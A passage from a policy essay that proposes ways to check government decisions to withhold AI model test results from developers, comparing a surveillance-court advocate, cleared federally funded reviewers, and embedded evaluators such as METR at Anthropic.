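The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance and normally hears only from the government. A 2015 law requires the court to name at least five outsiders whom judges can appoint to cases. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one of them or explain why that isn't appropriate. The appointed outsider can see secret material and argue against the government.

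For AI results, CAISI is the natural candidate. Its staff work with the developers and so could estimate how long a repair would take and whether a company probably already knows about the problem. Its weakness is that it answers to the same president as the NSA, and it reportedly received orders in 2026 to stop publishing its own findings.

Unlike the surveillance court, a committee of agencies has no judge to weigh the two sides, so the advocate could lose every time. The role would still be useful if each written objection went automatically to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. They would then know which decisions to review first, as long as the advocate didn't object to everything.

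### Cleared outside reviewers

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, nonprofit laboratories that do long-term work for the government. It suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check a cloud computing service before the government uses it.

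The proposal is about checking the tests and the standard, but the same people could also review decisions to withhold results. Their independence from the agencies is more doubtful. The Defense Department would choose the centers, and the NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing. That center may not want to tell Congress that the NSA was wrong, because its budget comes from the NSA. The federation admits that another step would take time and money, and time is short in a 30-day review. The reviewers could save some time by working alongside the testers from the first day.

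Anthropic said in its October 2026 update on independent evaluators that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside a large bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. This arrangement seems somewhat weaker than METR's position at Anthropic, since a group confined to one subject may not notice a problem in another.

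These evaluators can't see what the NSA has found, but they can make withholding less harmful. Six experienced testers inside a company may find the same ability or bypass on their own. The company would then know about the problem and could start fixing it, even though the government had withheld its results.

The government could place a few outsiders with security clearances inside its own testing program, where they would see each result and each decision to withhold one. If some of them also had access to a developer's tests, they could compare the two sets of results. For example, if a model scored 80 percent on a task in the NSA's tests and 30 percent in the company's, a reviewer could recommend telling the company that its tests were missing something, without revealing the NSA's method.

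The reviewers' freedom to publish would be the hardest part of METR's arrangement with Anthropic to copy. People who hold clearances generally have to let the government review what they write about their work, so the NSA could interfere with the publication of a critical report, which Anthropic has promised not to do with METR's. An agreement could limit the agency to removing specific secrets within a fixed time, say 30 days. It could also let the reviewers take the complete report to the intelligence committees without the NSA's permission. The public might see only a redacted version, but at least one body outside the executive branch would know what the government had withheld from the developer.
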